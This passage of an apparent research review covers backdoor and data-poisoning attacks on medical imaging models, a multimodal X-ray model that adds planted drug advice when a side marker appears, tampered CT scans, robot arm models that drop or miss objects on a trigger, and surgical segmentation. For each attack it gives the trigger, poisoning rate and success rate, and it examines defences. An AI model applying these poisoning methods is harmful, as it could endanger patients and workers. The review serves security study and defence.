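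Real mistakes in cancer datasets usually affect some diagnoses more than others, according to the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*. In the X-rays that Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues checked, the public labels missed nearly every enlarged heart. Stopping training early can't help there, because most images with that finding have the wrong label. Ma and colleagues also used collections with real mistakes, such as 3,100 eye photographs that community health workers had graded before experts agreed on the correct grades. They report that existing methods did substantially worse on real mistakes and on high rates of artificial ones.

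### Backdoors in skin, CT and endoscopy models

Early backdoor studies mostly attacked classifiers, which give one label per image. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so a patch used as a trigger would cover some of the pixels it has to label. *FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) therefore used a trigger that changes the whole image slightly. An image can be described as a sum of waves, from broad ones that set the overall shading to narrow ones that form fine detail. *FIBA* mixed the strength of the broad waves in an unrelated photograph into the medical image but left the position of every wave unchanged, so the shapes stay in place and only the shading shifts slightly.

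The experiments tested this on three tasks. In the table, overlap is the area shared by the model's outline and the correct outline, divided by the total area the two cover together.

| Task and dataset | Poisoning rate | Performance without trigger (clean model → backdoored model) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying skin lesions, 25,331 images | 10% | Accuracy 86.2% → 85.4% | 99.5% of images |
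| Outlining kidney tumours, 210 CT cases | 30% | Tumour overlap 56.2% → 54.5% | 71.4% of tumour pixels |
| Finding image faults in endoscopy, 2,147 frames | 20% | Detection score 19.4 → 19.5 | 16.6% of detections |

The skin classifier, a ResNet-50, labelled nearly every lesion image containing the trigger as actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun damage. The attack succeeded just as often when Feng and colleagues made ordinary moles the target, so the backdoor could make the model label a melanoma as a harmless mole.

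In the kidney test, the backdoored model labelled 71.4% of tumour pixels as healthy kidney when the trigger was present. The rate was 59.0% with a plain white patch as the trigger and 21.7% with a trigger that warps the image. The 71.4% figure probably overstates the effect of the poisoning, since even the clean model outlined tumours poorly and the paper doesn't report how often it made the same mistake. Better evidence is that the overlap between predicted and actual tumour regions fell from 54.5% to 21.0% when the trigger was added. No trigger worked well on endoscopy frames.

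Feng and colleagues controlled the training as well as the data, to model a hospital that hands its patient data to an outside company for training. They set the mix of clean and poisoned images in each batch and added correctly labelled images blended with other photographs. Blending an input with the wrong photograph triggered the backdoor 83% of the time without these extra images and 7% of the time with them.

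The white patch is closer to what someone with access only to the data could do, because it needs only altered images and false labels. On the skin images, it succeeded 99.9% of the time, and the model classified 86.1% of unaltered images correctly. But at a poisoning rate of 10%, an attacker would have to alter about 1,700 of the roughly 17,000 training images.

When several hospitals train a model jointly, an attacker who controls one participant's contribution has partial control over the training. *Secure yet fragile* tested backdoors planted by compromised participants. When the server averaged all participants' weights, attack success rates reached 99.93% on PathMNIST and 100% on TissueMNIST, a set of kidney cell images. Another way of combining the models, which lets each participant keep part of its model private, cut the success rate to 0% on abdominal CT images but remained highly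 vulnerable on TissueMNIST. The effectiveness of a defence may therefore depend on the kind of image.

### Prompt learning on medical foundation models

A hospital with few images may adapt a medical foundation model, which is already trained on a large collection of medical images and text. Some of these models classify an image by comparing its features with those of a phrase, such as "a histopathology image of" followed by the name of a tissue type. In prompt learning, the developer leaves the model unchanged and trains only a short prompt, a few lists of numbers that replace words in that phrase. A backdoor might seem harder to plant when so little is trained.

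Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) showed in *BAPLe* that a prompt is large enough to hold a backdoor. They tested four foundation models on three sets of chest X-rays and three of tissue slides, with 32 training images per class. Their trigger combined a small visible patch with faint noise, and they adjusted the noise and the prompt together during training. The next table shows their X-ray results at a stated poisoning rate of 5%.

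| Foundation model | X-ray dataset | Clean accuracy, clean prompt | Clean accuracy, backdoored prompt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | COVID-X | 82.2% | 80.5% | 99.4% |
| MedCLIP | RSNA18 | 60.3% | 61.0% | 96.5% |
| MedCLIP | MIMIC-CXR | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% |
| BioMedCLIP | COVID-X | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100% |
| BioMedCLIP | RSNA18 | 58.2% | 62.0% | 99.8% |
| BioMedCLIP | MIMIC-CXR | 35.1% | 36.8% | 99.6% |

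The backdoor worked in all six cases but was not always hidden. An ordinary test would reveal MedCLIP's 11-point loss on MIMIC-CXR. Several of the clean classifiers were also too weak for a hospital to use, so these results don't show that a backdoor would leave a good classifier's accuracy intact.

On a set of tissue slides, the attack succeeded 59% of the time when 1% of the images were poisoned, 95% at 3% and 99.9% at 5%. Hanif and colleagues give 8 images out of 288 as an example of 5%, but that is 2.8%, so the exact rates are uncertain. In either case, they needed fewer than 20 poisoned images. The attack failed when there were only two training images per class.

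Much of this efficiency comes from the attacker's control over training. With a simple patch, and no noise adjusted to the model, the success rate on X-rays ranged from 28% to 51% for MedCLIP, although it stayed above 94% for BioMedCLIP. The attacker is assumed to be a service provider that receives a few images from a hospital and returns a finished prompt. The hospital would not find the poison by checking its own images, because the provider adds it afterwards. Other hospitals might reuse the prompt, and *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) found that such backdoors carry over to other foundation models, though unevenly.

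### A trigger that X-rays already carry

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *BadToken*, tested a trigger that many X-rays carry anyway, the letter L that marks the patient's left side.

The study targeted a multimodal language model, which takes an image and an instruction and writes text. It used 2,000 chest X-rays from a public Kaggle collection, with a diagnosis for each written by GPT-4. The model was trained to describe an X-ray normally if it lacked the trigger, and to add the sentence "You should use the medicine 'badtoken'" if it had the trigger. The training used each image both with and without the trigger, so there is no poisoning rate to compare with other studies. The attacker in this scenario is a developer who controls all of the model's training and publishes the tampered model.

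On 50 test images, the backdoored model gave the advice 49 times with the trigger (98%) and once without it (2%). A clean model never gave the advice. Yuan and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the X-ray descriptions were, so clean accuracy is unknown.

An attacker who uses a white square as the trigger chooses the patients by adding the square to their scans. If the trigger is a side marker, the radiographer unknowingly sets off the backdoor during normal work, so the attacker no longer needs access to the scan but can't choose which patients are affected. This backdoor is also easier to discover, because ordinary test sets contain side markers but no white squares. A hospital that tried the model on its own X-rays would soon see the strange advice. A natural trigger is more dangerous if it is missing from the test set, for example because only one clinic uses that style of marker.

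A natural trigger is also harder to plant through poisoned data alone, because clean images with the same cue teach the model the normal answer. Suppose that 30% of clean X-rays have a left marker, and that poisoned X-rays with the marker make up 1% of the dataset. Only about one in 31 marked images comes with the bad advice, so training favours the normal answer. An attacker who runs the training can avoid this conflict by choosing which images to use. An auditor would see nothing odd about an L marker in the poisoned images, although the added sentence would stand out in the text.

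How the backdoor would behave in a clinic is unclear, because Yuan and colleagues don't say whether the 50 images without the trigger had real side markers. If the images had markers, the model had learned to recognise the particular L that the team inserted, and might ignore most real ones. If they had none, the false activation rate of 2% comes from images unlike those in most hospitals, where the backdoor might activate constantly.

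Fifty images are enough to show that the backdoor exists, since chance can't explain a rise from 0 to 49, but too few to measure precisely how often it activates by mistake. The 95% confidence interval runs from 89% to almost 100% for the success rate, and from less than 0.1% to about 11% for the false activation rate. For a hospital that takes 10,000 X-rays a year, this could mean anywhere from five false activations to more than a thousand. In a separate test on everyday photographs, Yuan and colleagues got nearly the same rates with 1,000 images as with 50. Testing more X-rays from the same collection would narrow the intervals, but wouldn't show how the model reacts to another hospital's machines and markers.

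The backdoor might not survive further training either. Yuan and colleagues note that general models need fine-tuning before medical use. On everyday photographs, fine-tuning with 500 clean images completely removed a backdoor of this type.

### Scans with false anatomy

Tampering can also change the anatomy that a scan appears to show. *CT-GAN* (2019) describes a system that adds lung nodules to CT scans or removes them. The system replaces a small cube of the scan with generated tissue that fits the surroundings. Three radiologists, with two to seven years of experience, examined 80 scans without knowing that some had been altered. The researchers also tested a lung cancer detector that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017.

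| Scans | Radiologists found cancer in | Detector found cancer in |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with added nodules | 29, 30 and 30 | 30 |
| 30 with nodules removed | 2, 3 and 4 | 4 |
| 10 unaltered, with cancer | 9, 10 and 10 | 10 |
| 10 unaltered, without cancer | 0, 0 and 0 | 0 |

The researchers then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans. Added nodules still fooled them 70% of the time and removals 90% of the time, and they also suspected some real scans. When the researchers used a cruder method, pasting nodules from other scans into ten healthy ones, the one radiologist they asked spotted all ten. Radiologists also struggle to identify X-rays that are entirely artificial. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists caught 45% of the generated images.

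To alter scans, an attacker also needs access to them. *CT-GAN* describes how researchers, with a hospital's permission, entered its radiology department at night and connected a small device to the CT scanner's network. They could then intercept scans, which the hospital sent without effective encryption. As a defence, the paper recommends that scanners digitally sign each scan so that viewing software can detect later changes.

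These experiments did not poison a model, because the cancer detector was trained on untampered data. Its output was reasonable for the altered scan it received. To show poisoning, the researchers would have had to train a detector on tampered scans and measure its mistakes on unaltered ones.

A realistic fake does not necessarily do much harm as training data. If a convincing fake nodule is labeled "nodule", the label matches the picture, so the model may learn something close to the truth even though the patient was healthy. Removing a nodule but keeping the scan's old label does more harm, because the model then learns to classify healthy tissue as cancer. The harm depends on how well the label matches the picture, whereas a radiologist judges whether the picture looks real. A white square in the corner is an effective trigger even though it looks obviously artificial. Realism mainly helps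 an attacker get the altered scan past human reviewers.

### Differences from a working hospital

The wrong-label experiments resemble careless data collection fairly well, because the researchers changed only the labels. The backdoor experiments are less like the usual scenario, in which an insider slips files into an archive, because Feng, Hanif, Yuan and their colleagues all ran the training themselves. The experiment with a simple patch on skin images comes closest to that scenario, but it used far more altered records than an insider could easily add. The success rates that Abtahi and colleagues quote for medical imaging don't show how well an insider's attack would work, since they come from laboratory benchmarks that include everyday photographs.

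The researchers also added their triggers digitally and mostly tested each model on images from the same collection they had trained it on. In a hospital, a scan may come from a different machine, and software may crop, shrink or compress it before the model receives it. These changes might erase a faint pattern. A visible marker would probably remain, but its size and position would vary more than in the experiments.

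No clinician used any of the backdoored models. A radiologist who looked at the X-ray might overrule a false "healthy" label. A doctor would probably question advice to prescribe an unknown drug called "badtoken", though the name of a real drug might attract less attention. The CT study did involve radiologists, but they read each scan without the patient's earlier scans, symptoms or biopsy results, which could expose a false nodule before treatment.

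The success rates also apply only to models that already contain a backdoor. A rate of 99% means that the trigger nearly always works in such a model, but it does not measure how many hospital models have a backdoor.

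## Experiments on robots

Robots turn a model's output into movement within a fraction of a second, so people usually see a mistake only as it happens, whereas a doctor can read a classifier's output and reject it before treating anyone.

### From a wrong detection to a wrong movement

Many machines use separate programs for perception and movement. In a car, a detector might report a stop sign, and a planning program then decides whether to brake. Gu and colleagues attacked such a detector, making it read a stop sign with a yellow Post-it on it as a speed limit sign. They didn't connect the detector to a car, where the planning program might have braked anyway if its map showed a junction.

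TrojanRobot, a 2024 attack, plants a backdoored component in a robot's software, and a visible object triggers it. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested TrojanRobot on a real robot arm with five models and five tasks, such as opening a drawer. With the object in view, the arm failed in 36% to 71% of trials, depending on the task and the model. In most of their tests in LIBERO, a popular simulator of tabletop tasks, the same attack succeeded 80% to 88% of the time. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower success rate on the real arm to changes in lighting, camera angle and background, which make a real object harder to recognise.

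A VLA produces no separate report that a planner could check, so a fault in perception comes out as a wrong movement. Many VLAs also predict a "chunk" of K movements at once, typically 10 to 100, which the robot carries out without using new images. Each movement is often a small displacement from the current position, so errors add up. If δ₀ is the error in the first movement, δ₁ the error in the second and so on, the arm ends the chunk off course by

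E = δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ_(K−1)

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SilentDrift* that an error of 1 mm per movement grows to 5 cm over 50 movements. In their simulations, an attack worked much better when the arm carried out four movements per prediction than when it carried out one. Developers can limit this buildup by having the model use new images after fewer movements. The two VLAs in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used new images after every five movements, which would limit the same error to 5 mm before the model could correct it.

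A demonstration records the camera images, the joint angles and the operator's movements throughout a task, along with a written instruction. To poison a demonstration, an attacker adds a trigger to the images, the instruction or the joint angles and changes the recorded movements. The attack can work even if the images show the task performed perfectly, because the model learns to copy the recorded movements even when they don't match the images.

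### A trigger word on a real arm

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested a poisoned VLA on a cheap robot arm. They trained SmolVLA, the small open model that learned from volunteers' recordings, to pick up a blue Lego brick and place it on a black square. They recorded 400 demonstrations, used 320 for training and set 80 aside. They first trained a base version on the clean demonstrations, then trained three copies of it further. The first copy got only the 320 clean demonstrations, the second got those plus one poisoned demonstration, and the third got those plus three poisoned ones, which made up 0.9% of its training set.

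Each poisoned demonstration was a clean one with three changes: the instruction began with the word "!Imperio", every movement became a command to hold one fixed arm position, and the first camera image repeated for the whole recording. The robot was supposed to work normally until someone used the word, then move to that position and stay there.

Each model went through 120 trials, for a total of 360. In 30 of the 120, the instruction didn't include the word. In the other 90, the word came at the start, in the middle or at the end. A trial counted as a success if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds.

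| Poisoned demonstrations | Success without the word (30 trials) | Success with the word (90 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

The word lowered the success rate by 22 points even in the model trained without poisoned data, probably because SmolVLA performs worse on unfamiliar instructions. With one poisoned demonstration, the word lowered success by 43 points, of which about 21 are due to the poisoning. With three, it lowered success by 50 points, of which about 28 are due to the poisoning. Comparing only the poisoned models' results with and without the word would therefore overstate the effect of the poisoning, by a factor of two with one demonstration. Bühler and Schutera mention the word's effect on the unpoisoned model as a limitation of their study.

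One poisoned demonstration also failed to teach the robot what the attacker wanted. Bühler and Schutera had the models predict the movements in 80 demonstrations they had set aside, and scored the predictions from 0 (the furthest from the operator's movements in the study) to 1 (the closest). The model with one poisoned demonstration scored 0.94 whether or not the instruction contained the word. The arm still moved roughly as it should, but it usually missed. With three poisoned demonstrations, the score with the word fell to 0.17 because the model mostly predicted the fixed position. This happened wherever the word appeared in the instruction, although it always came first in the poisoned demonstrations.

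The difference between 25 successes in 90 trials (no poisoning) and 6 in 90 (one poisoned demonstration) is too large to attribute to chance. The effect of the word alone is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 42 percentage points, because only 30 trials tested the unpoisoned model without the word. The claim that poisoning doesn't affect normal behaviour also rests on 30 trials per model. A success rate of 50% in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate from 31% to 69%, so the study could have missed a substantial drop.

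Bühler and Schutera also trained only one model for each row of the table, and another run might have given a different result. In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained each configuration three times in simulation, with the word "carefully" as the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 1.25%, the attack success rate averaged 67% with a standard deviation of 57 points, as would happen if two runs succeeded completely and the third failed. At 0.31%, the average was 31% and the standard deviation 53 points, as if only one run had worked. Bühler and Schutera may have been lucky, or "!Imperio" may be easier to learn than an ordinary word.

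Bühler and Schutera's study covers one task, one arm and one word, so it can't show how many poisoned demonstrations a larger dataset would need, and they leave that question open. They calculate that an attacker would need about 230 poisoned demonstrations to affect SmolVLA's public training collection if the attack depends on the share of demonstrations that are poisoned. A handful might be enough if it depends on the number of poisoned demonstrations instead, as Souly and colleagues found for attacks on language models.

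### Attacks through the data alone

The attacker in the SmolVLA study only has to contribute demonstrations, and the developer then trains the model as usual. *DropVLA*, *SilentDrift* and *State Backdoor* make the same assumption about training, but their triggers are visible marks or arm positions rather than words.

*DropVLA* targets a single action, opening the gripper, so that the robot drops whatever it is holding. In the poisoned demonstrations, a red dot appears in the corner of the camera image and the recorded gripper command switches from "closed" to "open". The researchers trained OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion weights, on 432 demonstrations of LIBERO tasks. At a poisoning rate of 0.31%, or one or two demonstrations, the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds after the dot appeared in 98.7% of tests. Without the dot, the robot completed 99% as many tasks as one trained on clean data.

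Changing the dot's shape or size hardly affected the attack, but moving it to the centre of the image cut the success rate from 99.5% to 0.5%. This may explain why the attack did much worse on a real arm. The trigger there was a blue cube that stayed in place on the table, but its position in the image changed as the robot and the camera view moved. The team poisoned 4% of the demonstrations, about thirteen times the lowest poisoning rate in simulation, and the attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials. They don't report how often an unpoisoned arm dropped objects, so the poisoning may have caused drops in fewer than 20% of trials.

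*SilentDrift* poisons one demonstration per task, or about 2% of the data, so that the recorded movements drift off course as the gripper approaches the object and the robot learns to narrowly miss it. The trigger is again a red dot in the image. The paper tests two VLAs in LIBERO and reports an attack success rate of 93.2% for one of them, which is the share of the robot's normal success that disappears when the dot is present. Before the poisoning, the robot completed 96.6% of its tasks. Afterward, it completed 95.3% without the dot and between 6% and 7% with it.

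At a poisoning rate of 1%, some tasks had no poisoned demonstration and the attack success rate dropped sharply, so the backdoor apparently didn't carry over well between tasks. In *DropVLA*, by contrast, a model poisoned on one group of LIBERO tasks also dropped objects in 96% of tests on another group. A near miss may be harder to learn from other tasks because it depends on where the object is, whereas opening the gripper is the same action in every task.

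The drift in *SilentDrift* is gradual for concealment rather than effectiveness, since a sudden shift worked about as well. Some robots have filters that flag abrupt changes in speed or acceleration. Based on the drift's formula, the team expects it to pass such filters because it starts and ends smoothly. Their attack experiments all ran in simulation, where the arm's motion is cleaner than in a factory.

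In *State Backdoor*, the trigger is the position of the arm at the start of a task. Guo and colleagues had 100 recordings for each of their five real tasks and poisoned 10% of them by slightly changing the starting position and reversing every recorded movement, so that left became right. In a comparison using SmolVLA, reversed movements gave attack success rates of 89% to 92%, while random movements gave 68% to 76% and did more damage to the robot's normal performance. Reversal works better because it follows a rule that a model can learn, whereas random movements look like noise.

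On the real arm, the attack success rate was between 90% and 98% for every combination of task and model, while success without the trigger fell by less than four percentage points. These are the highest real-robot rates in any of these studies with more than two tasks, but Guo and colleagues count any failed task as a successful attack. They don't report how often an unpoisoned model fails when it starts from the trigger position. In the SmolVLA study, an unfamiliar word cut an unpoisoned model's success nearly in half, and an unfamiliar starting position might do the same. Guo and colleagues searched for a small shift in position that was still effective, which makes a large effect less likely but doesn't rule it out.

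Some of the simulation results also suggest a problem with the measure. On the longest LIBERO tasks, two of the poisoned models failed 52% and 54% of the time from the normal starting position, while their attack success rates were 46% and 43%. If the attack success rate counts every failure, these models failed less often with the trigger than without it. Either the backdoor didn't work on these tasks, or the measure leaves out some ordinary failures.

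To use the backdoor, someone has to put the arm in the position that triggers it. Guo and colleagues suggest that a maintenance technician could do this, since technicians routinely reset the joints. They also propose a legitimate use, in which the owner of a dataset plants such a backdoor. If another company's robot later shows the planned behaviour from the trigger position, the owner has evidence that the company trained it on the dataset.

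### Attacks that control the training

*BadVLA* (2025) assumes that a customer pays an outside company to train the robot's model. The company first trains the part that processes images, so that adding the trigger to an image drastically changes its features, while the features of ordinary images stay the same. It then freezes this part and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations. The part that produces movements therefore never learns a wrong movement, but it fails when the trigger appears because it receives features unlike any it received in training. Checking the customer's demonstrations would not reveal the attack, since they contain no poison.

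The experiments used a coloured block, a mug or a stick as the trigger. In LIBERO, the backdoored OpenVLA completed 93% to 100% of its tasks without the trigger and at most 5% with it. An unpoisoned model completed at least 93% with the same triggers in view, so the objects alone did not cause the failures. After further training on clean demonstrations of other tasks, the attack still succeeded 71% to 100% of the time. INFUSE, a later attack, plants its backdoor in parts of the model that such training barely changes. In Guo and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, however, the *BadVLA* attack succeeded only 54% to 76% of the time.

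*BadVLA* also reports that poisoning the data alone failed. The poisoned data paired the trigger with random movements, and the trained robot couldn't complete any task, with or without the trigger. This is weak evidence against data poisoning, because *DropVLA* succeeded with one or two poisoned demonstrations and ordinary training. The random movements were probably part of the problem, since they did so badly in Guo and colleagues' comparison.

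Making a robot fail is easier than making it do a different job. Huang and colleagues tried to make a robot ignore its instruction and instead put an extra cup in the scene on a plate. They replaced 5 of 500 LIBERO demonstrations with demonstrations of the cup task but kept the original instructions. They also adjusted the cup's look, size and position to suit the model. They trained separate sets of added weights on the clean and poisoned demonstrations, then merged the weights. When the cup was present, the robot completed the cup task in 86.4% of tests. When it was absent, the robot carried out its instructions in 95.2% of tests, compared with 97.6% for a model trained on clean data.

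Robots trained under two earlier attacks, which mix clean and poisoned demonstrations in ordinary training, completed the cup task in only 8% and 15% of tests in the same setting, but failed at their original task in 94% and 87%. An unpoisoned robot failed in 5.6% of tests with the cup present, so the cup itself was hardly a distraction. The robots under the earlier attacks nearly always moved towards the cup and then went wrong while grasping, carrying or placing it, because a few poisoned demonstrations were enough to teach them to approach the cup but not to complete the task.

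The cup's design contributed more than the special training. The robot completed the cup task 20% of the time with an unadjusted cup and the full training method, and 69% of the time with the adjusted cup and a single set of added weights for all the demonstrations. An attacker who knew which model the victim used, but could only supply data, might therefore do much better than the two earlier attacks, though Huang and colleagues didn't test that case separately.

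They also tested the attack on a real robot arm, with two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones. The robot put the cup on the plate, as the attack intended, in 46 of 80 trials and failed at its instructed task in 72. The 46 trials are better evidence of a backdoor, because the robot failed at 40% of its instructed tasks even without the cup, and an ordinary failure wouldn't end with the cup on the plate.

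*TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker choose how the robot fails. The robot can close the gripper too early, grasp beside the object, let go too early or put the object down in the wrong place. Four harmless-sounding phrases, such as "Based on the task description", trigger the four failures. During training, the method compares the model's movements with and without the phrase and pushes the difference towards the chosen failure. On a real arm, with two tasks and 30 trials per condition, the robot failed in the chosen way 93% to 100% of the time. With a version of *DropVLA* that Liu and colleagues adapted for this purpose, it did so 0% to 43% of the time.

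They also trained models on the poisoned recordings without this comparison step. In LIBERO, a VLA called π0.5 still failed in the way the attacker chose 80% to 100% of the time. A variant of OpenVLA almost never opened the gripper too early, and closed it too early at most 23% of the time. Whether an attacker needs control of training may therefore depend on which model the developer uses.

The table compares the main experiments. Its last column mixes different measures because a robot can fail in many ways that the attacker didn't choose.

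| Study | Attacker controls | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Setting | Result with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | Data | Word | 0.9% (3 demonstrations) | Real arm | 0% of tasks completed (27.8% without poisoning) |
| Guo and colleagues | Data and starting position | Starting position | 10% | Real arm | 90–98% of tasks failed |
| *SilentDrift* | Data | Red dot | About 2% | Simulation | 93.2% of normal success lost |
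| *DropVLA* | Data | Red dot | 0.31% | Simulation | Gripper opened in 98.7% of tests |
| *DropVLA* | Data | Blue cube | 4% | Real arm | Attack succeeded in 20% of trials |
| Huang and colleagues | Data and training | Cup | 1% (5 of 500) | Simulation | Attacker's task completed in 86.4% of tests |
| Huang and colleagues | Data and training | Cup | About 1% | Real arm | Attacker's task completed in 57.5% of trials |
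| *BadVLA* | Training | Block, mug or stick | – | Simulation | 95–100% of tasks failed |

Attacks with visible triggers did worse on real robot arms than in simulation. The models and tasks also differed, so the gap may not be entirely due to the camera. Triggers that used a word or a joint angle worked well on real arms, possibly because lighting doesn't affect them.

### What the laboratory setting leaves out

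In the simulations of *SilentDrift* and *DropVLA*, software draws the red dot into the camera image at the right moment, which in *SilentDrift* is when the gripper comes within 15 cm of the object. Someone attacking a real robot would need to access its camera feed or place a real object so that it appears in the right part of the image at the right time. A trigger word is easier to deliver, but the attacker still has to get it into the robot's instructions.

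The studies measure what the model makes the arm do, but don't test whether a separate safety system would intervene. Industrial robots often have emergency stops, limits on speed and force, and sensors that halt the arm when a person comes close. *DropVLA* assumes that the attacker can't tamper with such systems. These systems might stop an arm that swings towards a worker, whatever the model predicts. They probably wouldn't prevent a near miss or a dropped object, because the arm stays within its permitted speed and area. *DropVLA* suggests an extra check before risky actions, which could delay opening the gripper if the forces on it don't match a normal release.

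Human operators would also notice some of these faults sooner than others. They would quickly notice an arm that freezes in one position, like the one in the SmolVLA study. A gripper that closes slightly too early looks like an ordinary mistake, and the real robots in the SmolVLA and cup experiments failed at 40% to 50% of their tasks even without a trigger. An operator might find that the failures kept following the same phrase, but only if someone kept a record of the instructions.

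None of the studies reports testing whether a reviewer looking for poison would find the altered demonstrations before training. Liu and colleagues had people check their demonstrations, but only to remove unusable ones, such as recordings with accidental collisions. The poisoned demonstrations in the SmolVLA study show a still picture for 15 seconds, which a reviewer would notice. In Huang and colleagues' demonstrations, the instruction mentions one object while the arm picks up another. The reversed movements in *State Backdoor* would be harder to spot by watching the video, but they would fail if someone replayed them on an arm.

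The experiments also provide little evidence about physical harm. The arms handled Lego bricks, cups, tennis balls and toy food on a table. The researchers counted failed tasks rather than damage or injuries, so dropping a glass bottle would count the same as dropping a toy apple.

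## Experiments on surgical video and factory inspection

A surgical assistance model analyses video from a camera inside the patient and displays the results to the surgeon. It usually doesn't move anything, so a wrong outline on the screen does harm only if the surgeon relies on it. A factory inspection model can have more direct effects, because a machine may sort parts by the model's scores without anyone checking.

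### What surgical models perceive

Some surgical models outline instruments and tissue in each frame, while others identify the stage of the operation or flag events. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* lists uses such as detecting bleeding and marking safe and unsafe places to cut during gallbladder and rectal surgery. Some models also check for the "critical view of safety", the point in a gallbladder removal when the surgeon has exposed enough to be sure which structures to cut.

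*Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* divides an operation into increasingly fine stages, from phases (such as closure) through steps and tasks to actions (such as a single cut). In a microsurgery study that it cites, models identified phases with over 95% accuracy and the finest activities with over 60%.

The labels are often less detailed than the task requires. *Robust Surgical Tools Detection in Endoscopic Videos with Noisy Data* (2023) describes a public set of 24,694 clips from a 2022 competition. Each clip has one label listing its instruments, and developers have to copy that label to every frame. In many frames, the label lists three instruments but at most two are visible. A model trained on such frames might learn to report scissors whenever an image shows tissue that surgeons usually cut with them.

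### Wrong outlines and wrong stages

*Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos* reports that few studies have thoroughly analysed how well surgical tool classifiers cope with wrong labels. Two studies provide better evidence on wrong outlines, using EndoVis 2018, a public set of robotic surgery videos.

In *Joint Class-Affinity Loss Correction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation with Noisy Labels*, Guo and Yuan (2022) trained networks on 1,639 images to outline the shaft, wrist and gripping tip of surgical instruments. They corrupted the training outlines in several ways and compared an ordinary network with their own method, which is designed to correct for such mistakes. They measured performance with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of the two outlines' areas.

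| Training outlines | Ordinary network | Guo and Yuan's method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74.8% | – |
| Half the labels switched at random | 68.4% | 74.1% |
| Rough ellipses | 58.9% | 71.4% |
| Drawn by a model trained on an older dataset | 57.9% | 61.7% |

They drew the smallest ellipse that fitted around each part, as a hurried annotator might, then randomly enlarged or shrank it. This did more harm than switching half the labels at random. Random mistakes largely cancel out, as they did in the tissue slide experiments, but an ellipse around a thin instrument nearly always includes some of the tissue beside it, and the network learns to include it too. Overlap fell most for the small wrist joint, from 65% to 42%. *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations* (2023) argues that realistic mistakes are connected distortions of the boundary, so experiments that scatter wrong pixels over the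 image probably understate the damage.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rectifying Noisy Labels with Sequential Prior*, corrupted whole videos. From the 15 training videos they picked a share at random, then enlarged, shrank, shifted or coarsened the outlines of organs and instruments in short runs of frames. On the four test videos, an ordinary network's average overlap (here the shared area divided by the total area the two outlines cover) fell as follows:

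| Training videos with corrupted outlines | Ordinary network | Cui and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | – |
| 30% | 50.4% | 52.9% |
| 50% | 42.9% | 50.3% |
| 80% | 33.4% | 41.4% |

Four videos is a very small test set, and even with clean training data the overlap ranged from 38% to 72% across them. The drop at 30% is still probably real, since the overlap fell on all four.

The method compares each pixel with the previous frame. If the pixel's features resemble those of another class more than its own, the method replaces its label with the network's prediction. This can catch an outline that jumps between frames, but probably not one that is wrong in the same way throughout. If the annotators always drew the safe cutting zone a few millimetres too wide, the labels would be consistent between frames and the model would learn the wide zone. The model would also score well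 if the same annotators had labelled the test videos.

There is less evidence on wrong phase labels. In *Loss Knows Best*, Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave stretches of video the wrong phase or swapped two neighbouring phases in Cholec80, a set of 80 gallbladder removal videos divided into seven phases. They were testing a method for finding label errors and didn't measure how much worse a phase model would get. *Robust Surgical Phase Recognition From Annotation Efficient Supervision* (2024) reports competitive results on the same dataset with as few as two labelled frames per video, where one mistake would make half of a video's labels wrong, but it leaves wrong labels to future work.

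### Backdoors in segmentation and video models

There appear to be no published experiments on deliberately poisoned surgical video. *FIBA*'s endoscopy test comes close, but its model detected image faults rather than organs or instruments. The best remaining evidence comes from experiments on street scenes and everyday video.

Lan, Gu and colleagues (*Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, 2023) attacked models that label every pixel of a street photograph. They added a small Hello Kitty picture to some training images, for example on a wall or the road, and relabelled the cars in those images as road. A model trained on this data labels cars as road whenever the picture is in view, but labels the rest of the scene normally. The picture doesn't have to touch a car, because these models also use a pixel's surroundings to classify it. The attack got harder as the picture got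 farther from the car, so they also gave some random pixels wrong labels, which pushes the model to use more of the image. In surgery, a model poisoned this way might label a duct as fat when an unusual clip appears at the edge of the view.

The attacker in that study can change only part of the training data. *ConSeg* (2025) likewise assumes an attacker who uploads poisoned images and annotations for others to use. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) showed that such an attacker can make a model miss objects, label objects that aren't there, or mistake one kind of object for another. Some of their backdoors activate only under a further condition, such as a car being red. None of the six defences they tested stopped the attacks reliably. To make an attack easier, they picked pairs of classes with similar features. Tissue on the two sides of a safe cutting line often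 looks alike, so it might be an easy pair to attack, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Poisoned data alone worked poorly against models that take directions from the user. One such model, SAM2, outlines an object that the user clicks on and follows it through a video, and researchers have adapted it for medical images. In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an attack in the style of BadNets succeeded at most about 5% of the time, because the click kept the model focused on the right object and it hardly learned the trigger. A second attack in the paper also controlled the training. It first trained the model to produce distinctive features for frames with the trigger, much as *BadVLA* did for robots, and then to return an empty outline for those features. With 5% of the data poisoned, this attack succeeded 95.3%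 of the time on everyday video.

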